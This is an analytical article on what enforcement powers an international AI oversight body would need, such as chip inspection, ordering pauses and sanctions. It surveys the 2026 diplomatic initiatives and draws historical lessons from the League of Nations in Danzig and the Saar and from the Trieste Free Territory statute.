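# Enforcement powers of international bodies overseeing AI development

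## What would an international AI authority have to enforce, and what exists today?

An international AI authority is a body that states would set up to oversee the development of artificial intelligence across borders. Heads of government, researchers and campaigners have all proposed one, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. No such body with binding powers over the leading AI states exists. Its designers would have to decide what it could do when a state or company broke a rule, and who would enforce its orders.

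An international authority might have only a few rules to enforce. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, proposes four duties that should bind developers from the outset. Independent evaluators would test the most powerful models before release. Developers would report serious safety incidents to a shared international registry within a fixed period, give advance notice of large training runs (the weeks of computation that produce a model), and show that they can suspend or withdraw a system that behaves dangerously.

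Breaches of these duties need very different responses. If a company files an incident report late, a fine may be enough to prevent a repeat. If a company starts a large training run without notice, the run may still be going when the authority hears of it, and somebody has to stop it. Releasing an untested model is worse. If the company published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, thousands of people may already have copies that no order can recover.

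Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to a rule, and enforcement means stopping, reversing or punishing a breach. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center and compares the total with the owner's declaration is verifying, while an official who orders the power off is enforcing. A body can be very good at verification and have no means of enforcement. But even an authority that only verifies needs a way to respond when inspectors are refused entry, because they can verify nothing there until someone enforces their right to enter.

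### What inspectors could see and switch off

Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, the chip that commonly serves as a unit for counting the others, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers use for training, and in practice they get perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would therefore take

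10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The chips alone would draw some 70 megawatts, before anyone has cooled or connected them.

This is why most proposals start from hardware. A data centre of that size needs a very large power supply, a cooling plant, and chips from a few manufacturers. The adviser in The Indian Express calls advanced semiconductors the industry's principal physical choke point. Inspectors can count chips, read electricity meters and check delivery records. They will have more trouble telling what the chips are doing, since the same machines used to train a new model are also used to answer customers' questions. A developer who spreads a training run over several smaller sites is also harder to spot.

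Cutting power to a data center stops a training run at once, but developers save copies of the half-trained model at intervals and can resume training from the last copy on other chips in another country. To make a halt last, an authority would have to secure those saved files as well as the data center.

### The ladder of powers

The powers an authority might hold range from asking questions to sending troops, but they can only be ranked roughly by severity, since cutting off a company's supply of chips may hurt it far more than a fine would.

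| Step | What it would mean for AI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Owners declare their chips, planned training runs and incidents | A duty to answer, and some way of noticing a false answer |
| Inspect | Inspectors enter a data centre, count chips, read logs and meters | Entry, which the host state can grant or refuse |
| Publish a finding | The authority names the party in breach | Rules that let it publish without the accused party's agreement |
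| Order a pause | A developer stops a run or holds back a release | A binding duty to obey, and someone on the spot who can stop the machines |
| Withdraw chips or market access | States stop shipments, bar the rental of computing power or close their markets | The states that make the chips or have the customers |
| Fine | A company pays for a breach | A court or regulator that can reach its assets |
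| Sanction | States freeze assets, cut trade or ban travel | Agreement among the sanctioning states, or a UN Security Council decision |
| Take over a site | Outside staff hold the keys, the power switches and the accounts | The host state's agreement, or force |
| Use force | Police or soldiers enter a site, or a state destroys it | Someone willing to send them, and a legal ground for doing so |

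Any of these steps may target a state that has joined the agreement, a company inside such a state, or a state that has stayed out.

A member state has agreed to the rules in advance, so the authority can hold it to them. But the authority needs the state's cooperation again when inspectors arrive, because the state's own police control the road to the data centre. A government that has changed its mind can delay visas, dispute the inspectors' mandate or leave the treaty. Such resistance is an inconvenience for the lower enforcement steps, but it makes a site takeover nearly impossible unless the authority can call on people with the means to overrule the local police.

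A state consents to a treaty on behalf of its companies, and it has the courts, licensing offices and bailiffs to enforce the treaty against them. The obvious route is for the international authority to address the state and for the state to coerce the company. This works well as long as the government wants the company stopped, but badly when it regards the company as a national champion. The authority would avoid that problem by acting directly on the company, but some country's domestic law would have to give its orders effect. The European Union, whose Commission can fine AI providers, is the best-developed example of a body above the state with such a power.

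Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. An international AI authority therefore has no right to inspect or order a pause in a state that hasn't consented. Members can still control their own exports and decide who sells in their markets without anyone else's permission. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members to pool their markets and admit only AI companies that accept mandatory testing before release and independent audits.

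The United States already restricts access to AI chips unilaterally. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rented access matters because a buyer who cannot import a chip can still use one over the internet.

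Cutting off chips also has limits, because it only delays the target and each cut-off gives it a reason to become less vulnerable to the next. The most advanced chip that Chinese firms could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own supply. He thought the firms were "probably many years behind", though he is an interested party. President Trump said, in remarks quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), that if America does not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

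### What the Security Council can order

The UN Security Council is the remaining legal route for compelling a state that has not consented, or has withdrawn its consent. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order all UN members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the target, and if it considers such measures inadequate, it can turn to armed force. Article 25 obliges members to carry out its decisions. The Council has no army, because no state ever concluded the agreements on standing forces that the Charter's drafters had planned, so in practice it authorises willing states to act. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it by voting against it.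 A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

The Security Council could probably find a legal basis for acting on AI. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace and ordered every state to pass laws to keep them out of the hands of non-state groups. It could treat a dangerous training run in a country without powerful allies as the same kind of threat. But the United States and China, the two leading AI states, can both veto Council action, so an authority that can only refer breaches to the Council would have no remedy for a breach by either government, or by any company that either chooses to protect.

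American policy may make this worse. In the remarks reported by KJZZ, Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he follows through, more of the machines that an authority would most want to inspect will be in the United States, which can veto any consequence of refusing an inspection.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

The most concrete move towards an authority came from smaller powers. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies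 to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider founding an international institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

This is modest measured against the ladder, since enabling verification covers the first two steps at most and convening states adds no enforcement power. The signatories do not ask for power to order a pause or punish anyone. Nor do they call for a slowdown in research, as the Romanian outlet DCNews, relaying Politico, pointed out in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because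 it was part of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take it up.

The United States, China and India did not sign. France and the United Kingdom were also missing at the launch, and Russia is not on the published list, so the statement began with no support from permanent members of the Security Council. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed it by late October, according to PYMNTS. The coalition has some leverage over chips because the Netherlands signed, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. But the statement only commits the Dutch government to explore an international authority, so signing it does not show that the government would use ASML's position to support one.

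On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The external auditors therefore have no useful power of inspection, because each company can decide what its auditor sees.

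The talks between the United States and China matter more for enforcement, because no authority can bind the two leading AI states unless both agree. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

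An alert channel falls below the first step of the ladder because each government decides what to tell the other. The channel was also unfinished a week after Bessent's speech. Neither side had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The agreement is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There is therefore no text to verify compliance against and no definition of a "major" operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed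 to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In Shenzhen, a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, and he answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. On 20 November, Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

Still, joint guardrails of any sort were a change for a president who had spent the autumn promising not to stifle the technology. They are also far from an international authority. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and he seems likelier to accept a deal between two governments than a body with its own inspectors.

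It is uncertain whether the second round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month.

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes an annual report that synthesises existing research. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel has no right to demand a company's unpublished test results or to enter a data centre. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss such findings, and it cannot make binding decisions.

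The adviser in The Indian Express would give both bodies deadlines of months and make a few rules compulsory. He cites the UN's record on cyber security as a warning. A group of government experts first met on the subject in 2004, and in 2015 it produced 11 norms of responsible state behaviour, which the General Assembly endorsed. Two decades after the first meeting, the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue.

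In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. As Chinese officials first presented it, the organisation would coordinate development, align rules and spread access to the technology, above all for poorer countries. These are the functions of a forum and an aid programme, and they did not include inspecting data centres or penalising breaches.

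At the end of 2026, governments had agreed to talk, warn each other and explore options. The strong enforcement powers belonged to individual states, or to the EU within its own market. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that go much further, but none of them binds any government.

### Why compare AI with Danzig or Kosovo?

Few international bodies have had the power to give orders about something that strong states want for themselves, but there are precedents. The League of Nations protected the Free City of Danzig, which lay between Germany and Poland, and governed the Saar, between Germany and France. After the Second World War, the victors designed a Free Territory of Trieste between Italy and Yugoslavia. In the 1990s, international officials gained governing powers in Bosnia and then in Kosovo.

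In each case an outside body held written powers over a contested place, and neighbours with far larger armies had their own plans for it. The drafters of those powers had to settle who would command the police, who could declare an emergency and who would intervene if the local authorities refused an order. The designer of an AI authority faces the same questions. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates are a guide to only some of them, because their founders gave them access to sites but no power to govern.

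The comparison with Danzig is weak in two places. First, a model can be moved, unlike a city. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive and would cross a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour, so guards around a data center couldn't be sure that no copy had left. Second, running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did.

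The other weakness is political. All five arrangements followed a war, and the states that gave up control had lost that war or were under heavy pressure to settle. The United States and China have suffered no such defeat, and they would be handing over something they already hold on their own soil. The precedents are most useful for data centres, which stay in one place and have entrances that some police force must guard. They are much less useful for a finished model once a copy has left the data centre.

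## What could the League of Nations enforce in Danzig and the Saar?

Danzig, now Gdańsk in Poland, was a German port at the mouth of the Vistula when the First World War ended. The Allies had promised the new Polish state access to the sea, and Danzig was the obvious harbour, but about 95% of its residents spoke German (Somogyi, 2018, *Comparison of the situation of Freistaat Danzig and Saarland*), so the Allies gave it to neither Germany nor Poland. In November 1920 the city and the surrounding countryside, with some 400,000 people, became a Free City under the protection of the League of Nations, which the peace treaties had set up to prevent another war.

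The League also took charge of the Saar, a coalfield on the French border, in the same year. A League commission governed the Saar, while in Danzig the League's representative oversaw an elected local government. Both territories were German-speaking and had to deal with the Nazis after 1933, so they allow a rough comparison of weak powers with strong ones.

### The terms of the Danzig settlement

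Articles 100 to 108 of the Treaty of Versailles, reproduced in full in German History in Documents and Images' *Versailles Treaty* (1919), deal with Danzig. Germany gave up the territory under Article 100, and the Allies undertook in Article 102 to make it a Free City under the League's protection. Article 103 created a High Commissioner, who would live in Danzig, agree a constitution with the city's representatives, and deal "in the first instance" with every dispute between Danzig and Poland over the treaty. The League would guarantee the constitution.

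Article 104 listed what Poland was to get, and a convention that Poland and Danzig signed on 9 November 1920 filled in the details. The city joined the Polish customs area, but its own officials collected the duties under the supervision of Polish inspectors. Poland controlled the Vistula and the main railway lines and could open its own postal and telegraph service in the port. A board with equal numbers of Poles and Danzigers managed the harbour, and the League would choose its chairman if the two sides could not agree on one. Poland also conducted the city's foreign relations but had to consult Danzig before concluding any treaty that affected the city.

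The treaty did not explain what "protection" or "guarantee" would mean in practice. On 17 November 1920 the League Council, the small body of states that took the League's main decisions, adopted a definition by the Japanese delegate, Viscount Ishii. *Free City of Danzig*, a UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine paper extracted from the League's history of its first ten years, quotes him at length. Protection meant that the League would defend the city's territory and independence against foreign aggression, as it would for a member state. The guarantee meant that the League had to approve the constitution and any change to it, and that the city's political life must always follow it. Ishii's definition covered an attack from outside fairly well, but it named no penalty for an elected Danzig government that ignored the constitution, which was the main problem after 1933.

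### What the High Commissioner could and could not do

| Power | The High Commissioner's position in Danzig |
|---|---|
| Decide disputes | He ruled first on disputes between Danzig and Poland, and either side could appeal to the Council |
| Block treaties | He could veto a treaty's application to Danzig if the Council found it incompatible with the city's status |
| Control arms | Danzig needed the League's prior consent for a military base, a fortification or a munitions factory |
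| Annul laws or dismiss ministers | He had no such power and could only report breaches of the constitution to the Council |
| Command police | He had none, because the police answered to the Senate, the city's government |
| Command troops | He had none, but in an urgent case he could ask Poland to send some |
| Declare an emergency | He had no power to rule by decree, so the request to Poland was the nearest thing to it |

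Poland was responsible for defending Danzig, and for keeping order there if the local police could not. The High Commissioner was supposed to ask the League Council for instructions first, but if there was no time, he could call for Polish help directly. The troops had to leave once he decided they were no longer necessary. The Council could also arrange for other League members to take part.

The arrangement was quite well drafted, because the High Commissioner in Danzig could start a military operation without waiting for a vote and could also end it. But the only soldiers he could summon quickly were Polish. Most Danzigers feared Poland, and he spent most of his time settling their disputes with it. Polish troops appear never to have entered the city at a High Commissioner's request.

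Poland argued that its warships had a right to enter and anchor in Danzig's harbour, partly because a state responsible for defending a port needed its navy there. In 1931 the Council asked the League's court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, whether the treaties or the League's decisions gave Poland that right. In *Polish War Vessels in the Port of Danzig*, the judges answered that they did not. A possible future request for help gave Poland no right to station forces in the harbour beforehand, and the two sides had to settle the matter by agreement the following year.

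The League had more success with arms production. Danzig had a rifle factory formerly owned by the German government, and in the Free City's first months there was a plan to make 50,000 rifles there for Peru. The Council refused permission and ordered the factory to close in July 1921, according to the US Office of the Historian's *Section XI.—Free City of Danzig (Art. 100 to 108)*, the State Department's annotated edition of the treaty. Few of the League's orders in Danzig were as blunt or as effective. It helped that the Allied powers still owned the factory and Danzig only managed it. It also helped that production was illegal without the League's permission, so nobody had to prove that these particular rifles were dangerous. An AI authority that had to approve large training runs in advance would have the second advantage, though probably not the first.

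### Did he overrule parliament sixty times?

In the 1920s the High Commissioner mostly ruled on disputes about railways, postboxes, passports, the harbour police and the flag of the Harbour Board. One side or the other appealed against most of his rulings. Until December 1927, Danzig was on the agenda of almost every Council session, according to the extract circulated by the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine.

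A typical case concerned who should represent Danzig at international conferences. According to a report in the Official Journal of the League of Nations, the High Commissioner ruled in August 1922 and both Danzig and Poland appealed. They then negotiated under his supervision, reached an agreement in Paris in January 1923 and withdrew their appeals. In 1925 the Council tried to discourage appeals made only as a tactic by letting the High Commissioner consult the League's technical experts before he ruled. The number of appeals fell, and from the end of 1927 until at least 1930 the two governments settled all their disputes between themselves.

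In an essay for Compact on plans to govern Gaza, Heather Penatzer describes a much more powerful High Commissioner, who "wielded ultimate authority" and overruled the local parliament more than sixty times. She doesn't list the occasions or cite a source, and neither the treaty nor the 1920 convention gave him any power to overrule parliament. The most likely explanation is that the sixty were his rulings in disputes between Danzig and Poland, which were published every year. This is a guess, but there were certainly enough disputes, since the League of Nations (1923) congratulated the two governments on settling about thirty questions in two weeks. Such rulings, however, could just as well go against Poland as against Danzig.

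The count is therefore poor evidence that he dominated the city's politics. Drawing on archives in Geneva and New York, Lemay-Hébert (2026) finds in *International Leviathans* that the authority of League officials in both Danzig and the Saar was "quite limited" in practice, because great-power politics kept them from playing their full role. The treaty texts support this finding for Danzig. The Saar is a harder case because the League's powers there were enormous on paper.

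### The Westerplatte, 1933

The Westerplatte is a peninsula at the entrance to Danzig's harbour. In 1924 the Council let Poland use it for unloading and storing munitions, and later let Poland keep a guard of 88 men there. A special police force under the Harbour Board kept order in the port. In February 1933 the Danzig authorities replaced this force with their own police, and on 6 March Poland landed 120 extra soldiers on the Westerplatte without warning.

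The League called this "direct action", meaning that one side changed the situation on the ground instead of taking its complaint to the High Commissioner. The index of the League's journal in the Free City Sourcebook lists both the Polish guard and the harbour police under that heading, so the Council treated the two moves as parts of one problem.

The dispute took a week to settle. The parties reached an agreement at Geneva on 13 March, and the Council took it up the next morning. The Danzig police would leave the port, the special harbour police would return, and Poland would withdraw the 120 men, according to a wire report in Papers Past's *Danzig Dispute*. The president of the Danzig Senate promised that Polish interests on the Westerplatte would be safe. Other delegates praised the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, for his handling of the affair.

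The League had reversed Poland's unauthorised troop landing without having any troops of its own. Each side gave up something it had recently seized and got back something it had recently lost. The breach was also easy to undo, and anyone in the harbour could see whether the soldiers had gone. The settlement is weaker evidence of what the League could have done if Poland had refused. Poland was the state that was supposed to supply troops in an emergency, so the High Commissioner could hardly have asked it to expel its own soldiers.

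Some people noticed the flaw at the time. In May 1933, with Danzig's elections due at the end of the month, a British member of parliament named Cocks asked Simon to recommend sending a mixed League force to the city "and not a Polish one". Simon replied that he could not answer that in response to a supplementary question (Hansard, the record of the British parliament, 1933), and no mixed force was sent.

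### The penal decrees of 1935

The Nazis won 38 of the 72 seats in Danzig's parliament in 1933 and formed the government that June. To change the constitution, they needed a two-thirds majority and the League's consent. They won only 43 seats in a special election in April 1935, and the city's own High Court later reduced that number because of their campaign methods. So they left the constitution in place and governed by decree.

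Two decrees of 29 August 1935 changed Danzig's criminal law so that judges could punish an act that no statute prohibited, if it offended against the basic ideas of a penal law and "sound popular feeling". Three opposition parties, the Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre and the German Nationalists, petitioned the League. In September its Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the decrees were compatible with Danzig's constitution. The Court answered on 4 December, by nine votes to three, that they were not.

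The Council adopted the opinion on 24 January 1936. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told his colleagues that the Senate was already amending the decrees, according to the minutes in the League of Nations' *Free City of Danzig* (1936). The Senate had also agreed to revoke an earlier decree protecting the "good name" of Nazi organisations and to compensate two municipal employees, Luck and Schmode, whose dismissal had violated the constitution. Newspapers that the police had banned would be able to appeal to a court. The procedure had taken about five months from petition to adoption.

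Before the meeting, the Senate had objected that the League could not annul an act of the Free City or declare a court judgment unconstitutional, because that would mean exercising powers of state that the constitution reserved to Danzig. Eden replied in his report that the League's guarantee was a separate function, and that no decision by a Danzig government, parliament or court could prevent the League from intervening when the constitution was broken. He did not claim that the League had a power of annulment. His answer was legally sound, but it left amending the decrees to the people who had issued them.

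For a while the Senate carried out the Council's specific recommendations, as the High Commissioner, the Irish diplomat Seán Lester, reported in May 1936. But his annual report for 1935 had already recorded his impression that every Council meeting that year had intensified the policy the Council deplored. The Senate would repeal one decree while its police suspended another opposition newspaper. When the last High Commissioner arrived in March 1937, the constitution "had been stripped of all liberally-conceived principles", according to a passage quoted by the Office of the Historian.

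The court's opinion gave the opposition a clear ruling and led a hostile government to make real amendments. It had the most effect on texts that could be read in Geneva, such as the wording of a decree. The Council had no comparable way to control what police did in the street, and it postponed Lester's proposal for a commission of investigation. An AI authority could have the same problem with a developer that rewrites its safety policy whenever inspectors object but continues training as before.

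### The sidelining of Seán Lester, 1936

Lester's letter to Geneva of 30 June 1936, which the League of Nations (1936) printed for the Council, describes in detail how his position collapsed. On 12 June about 700 members of the German Nationalist Party held a private meeting. Hecklers, apparently Nazi stormtroopers, got in and were thrown out, and attackers then stormed the hall. Hospitals treated about fifty people, and one stormtrooper died. Albert Forster, who led the Nazi party in Danzig, blamed the opposition and announced he would restore order within three weeks. He commanded several thousand uniformed men but held no public office in the city, and he said he answered only to Hitler.

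The power to request Polish troops existed for just this kind of unrest, but Lester did not use it. He urged Arthur Greiser, the president of the Senate, to have the police act promptly and impartially. He also sent formal notes and asked the German consul-general to warn Berlin about Forster, who held a German government post. The Polish representative complained daily about assaults on Poles. On 20 June Greiser banned all political meetings and demonstrations, including Nazi ones, and Lester believed that a very dangerous crisis had passed.

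There were good reasons not to call in the Poles. Germany and Poland had signed a declaration of friendship in January 1934, and that year Danzig and Poland suspended proceedings in eighteen pending disputes, according to the High Commissioner's report for 1936 in the journal of the League of Nations. Poland had little wish to quarrel with Hitler over the rights of Danzig's German opposition parties. It did insist on the safety of Poles, and seems to have got what it wanted. Poland had an army, and the Senate responded better to it than to the League's High Commissioner, promising it full satisfaction for the assaults. The stormtroopers' leader also threatened to expel men who attacked Poles again.

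Five days after the ban, the German cruiser *Leipzig* arrived on a visit. The agreed programme required its officers to call on Lester, but at the last moment Greiser told him that they had orders not to come. According to Papers Past's *Danzig and the League*, Greiser used the Council's meeting on 4 July to demand, in the name of "the whole German people", a revision of the city's relations with the League, and Eden replied that the Council would deal only with its agenda. In Berlin, the Nazi party newspaper declared that Lester must go.

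The *Leipzig* affair was an insult to the League's own representative in Danzig. The Council expressed its full confidence in him, then decided that the affair was "of an international character" (League of Nations, 1936, July minutes) and passed it to Poland, which conducted Danzig's foreign relations. This formal reason for referring the matter let the Council avoid a confrontation with Germany. A future AI authority that can refer its cases to another body would face the same temptation.

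In May the Council had extended Lester's appointment through 1937, a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1936). By October it had decided to replace him. The League promoted Lester to deputy secretary-general, but this also removed him from his post, as Germany wanted. Greiser still complained that the Council had made the decision without a Danzig delegate present, according to Papers Past's *Protest from Danzig*, although he had refused in advance to send one.

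Lester's successor, the Swiss historian Carl Burckhardt, worked mostly by persuasion. He got the Senate to postpone anti-Jewish laws from January to November 1938, which gave some people ten more months to leave. In August 1939 Forster made himself head of state, and on 1 September, as Germany invaded Poland, he abolished the constitution and declared Danzig part of the German Reich.

### The Saar, where the League governed

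The Treaty of Versailles gave France the coal mines of the Saar and put the territory under the League for fifteen years, after which the inhabitants would vote on whether to join France, return to Germany or stay under the League. A Governing Commission of five ran the territory, with one French member, one local resident and three members from other countries. The League's Council appointed them for a year at a time and could dismiss them.

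An annex to the treaty gave the commission all the governing powers that the German Empire, Prussia and Bavaria had held in the Saar. It decided by majority, hired and fired officials, and operated the railways. It had to consult elected representatives before changing a law or introducing a tax, but did not have to follow their advice. Under paragraph 33 it also interpreted its own mandate, and its interpretation bound France and Germany. The High Commissioner in Danzig had less authority, and most of his rulings were appealed.

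The commission was weaker in policing. Paragraph 30 made it responsible for protecting people and property, but prohibited military service and allowed only a local gendarmerie. That force was tiny at first, and the commission's first chairman, the Frenchman Victor Rault, relied on several thousand French soldiers who had stayed in the territory. Germany protested that their presence violated the treaty. The Council repeatedly asked the commission to build up the gendarmerie so that the troops could leave, which they did in 1927. A guard of up to 800 men, recruited from several countries' armies to protect the railways, remained until 1930.

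The commission's emergency powers were tested hardest in 1923, when more than 70,000 miners went on strike. In March the commission issued a decree that threatened up to five years in prison for disparaging the Treaty of Versailles, the League or the commission itself. The decree provoked an outcry in the British parliament, where critics considered it harsher than a League government should need. The commission withdrew it in June, and in July the Council questioned the commission's members in Geneva. The episode suggests that the Council could control the League's agents when a powerful member insisted, but only after people had lived under the decree for about three months. Somogyi, by contrast, argues that no body controlled those agents in either territory.

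After Hitler took power, most of the Saar's parties merged into a German Front under Nazi leadership. The commission's last chairman, Geoffrey Knox of Britain, had far greater legal powers than Lester had in Danzig, and he used them to ban party uniforms and suspend newspapers. But he doubted whether his local police would obey him against a movement that many of them supported and that was likely to employ them within a year. In 1934 the Council allowed him to recruit police abroad, but few came, so he needed soldiers.

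### The plebiscite force

In early December 1934, France and Germany agreed on a price for the mines if the Saar went back to Germany. France had earlier said that it might send troops to keep order if Knox asked, which alarmed the German government. The French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, then told the Council that France would rather stay out and let others keep order. Eden offered British troops on condition that other states contributed and that both France and Germany agreed. Germany agreed, and the Council approved the force within days.

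The international force in the Saar had about 3,300 soldiers: some 1,500 from Britain, 1,300 from Italy, 260 from Sweden and 250 from the Netherlands. British Major-General John Brind commanded them, and they were in place by Christmas. The commission and its police remained responsible for everyday order, with the soldiers there to help in an emergency. With roughly one soldier for every 250 inhabitants, the force was large enough to discourage a riot but could not have stopped the German army.

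On 13 January 1935, about 90% of voters in the Saar chose Germany, and there was no serious violence during the vote. The League handed the territory over on 1 March, after the international force had left. The force was the first of its kind and a precursor of modern peacekeeping.

### Why did the League do better in the Saar?

The main reason to think legal powers mattered is that they determined what the Nazis could gain from an election. In Danzig, an election gave them the government, the police and the right to issue decrees, and the High Commissioner then had to ask them to restrain themselves. In the Saar, no election could do that before 1935, because the commission appointed the officials. Knox's wide mandate also made it easy to send troops in December 1934, since a lawful government could ask for help. However, Knox had nearly every power a government can have and still could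 not trust his police. The treaty could not ensure that people would carry out his decrees.

Soldiers made the difference in the Saar in the last weeks before the vote, and they came from countries with no claim to the territory. Danzig had no such force. Its High Commissioner could, on paper, call on the far larger Polish army, but a Polish patrol in Danzig would have looked like the start of an annexation, whereas a Dutch or Swedish patrol in Saarbrücken did not. The French garrison of the early 1920s had caused the League the same kind of trouble in the Saar.

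What the League could enforce in the Saar and Danzig depended mostly on great-power agreement. The 3,300 troops in the Saar could do their job because Germany had accepted them and France had chosen to stay out. In Danzig, the League's High Commissioner had no police or troops of his own. He did well enough through most of the 1920s, when Poland and Danzig both wanted their disputes settled, but achieved little once Germany wanted the League out. By October 1938 Poland, the city's appointed defender, was proposing to replace the League's guarantee with a German-Polish agreement. If Lester, the High Commissioner in 1936, had held the Saar commission's powers, he could have outlawed Forster's men, but he would still have needed a force to disarm them.

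Germany also gave up unusually little by agreeing in the Saar. It expected to win the vote, and a riot could only have given others a reason to postpone the result. Somogyi points out that the Saar regime had a fixed end, whereas nobody knew how long Danzig's would last. A state may put up with outside control for a few more weeks if it gets what it wants afterwards. So the plebiscite shows that the League could keep order during a process that the strongest neighbour welcomed. It doesn't show whether those 3,300 soldiers would have stayed, or been any use, if the Saarlanders had voted to remain under the League and Hitler had refused to accept the result.

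This makes Danzig the more worrying precedent for an AI authority. Its drafters planned for enforcement and named a country to carry it out, but that country had other priorities by the time the High Commissioner needed it, sixteen years later. The drafters of the 1947 Trieste settlement tried to give their governor more power of his own. An agreement on AI would also have to ensure that the people who carry out the authority's orders do not all come from one interested state, and that they are still willing to act when that state changes its mind.

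## Why were the emergency powers written for Trieste never used?

Trieste is a port at the head of the Adriatic. It was Austria-Hungary's main harbour until 1918, when Italy took it, and Yugoslav partisans captured it from the Germans in May 1945. Most people in the city spoke Italian and most in the villages around it spoke Slovene, so both countries had a claim. British and American troops held Zone A, which covered the city and a strip of coast to the north-west, and the Yugoslav army held Zone B, to the south. Under the peace treaty that Italy signed in February 1947, the two zones were to become a Free Territory under the protection of the UN Security Council.

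The treaty gave the Governor of the Territory far more power than the League's High Commissioner had in Danzig. In an emergency he could give orders on his own authority and take command of the police. But the Security Council never appointed a Governor, and in 1954 Italy and Yugoslavia divided the Territory between them.

### What the Governor could block

Annex VI of the treaty is the Territory's Permanent Statute, and Annex VII sets the rules for the transition. Both are in *Free Territory of Trieste*, which the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's committee on Jerusalem circulated in 1949. Under Article 11 of the Statute, the Security Council would appoint the Governor for five years after consulting Italy and Yugoslavia, but neither country could refuse a candidate. The Governor could not be a citizen of either country or of the Territory. The UN would pay his salary, and he could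 take instructions only from the Security Council. The Council could suspend him for failing in his duties and dismiss him after an investigation and a hearing.

An elected Assembly was to make the laws and choose the government. If the Governor thought a law contradicted the Statute, he had ten days to send it back. If the Assembly insisted, he had to report the dispute to the Security Council, and the law could not take effect unless the Council directed it. He could also delay the constitution, suspend the government's administrative measures and block treaties with other states.

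In Trieste, the law would have had to wait for a decision, whereas in Danzig a bad decree stayed in force while the League was deciding. This mattered because the drafters had to expect Security Council vetoes to leave many disputes undecided.

| Matter before the Security Council | Result if the Council could not agree |
|---|---|
| The Governor sends back a law and the Assembly insists on it | The law stays out of force |
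| The Governor suspends an administrative measure | The suspension apparently continues |
| The Governor proposes a measure and the government refuses | Nothing happens, unless the case is urgent enough for an emergency order |
| The Governor gives an emergency order | The order stands |
| The Council has to choose a Governor | The occupying armies stay |

A deadlock in the Council would have helped the Governor in most of these cases, or at least not stopped him. But the Council first had to choose a Governor, and a deadlock over that choice benefited the armies already in Trieste.

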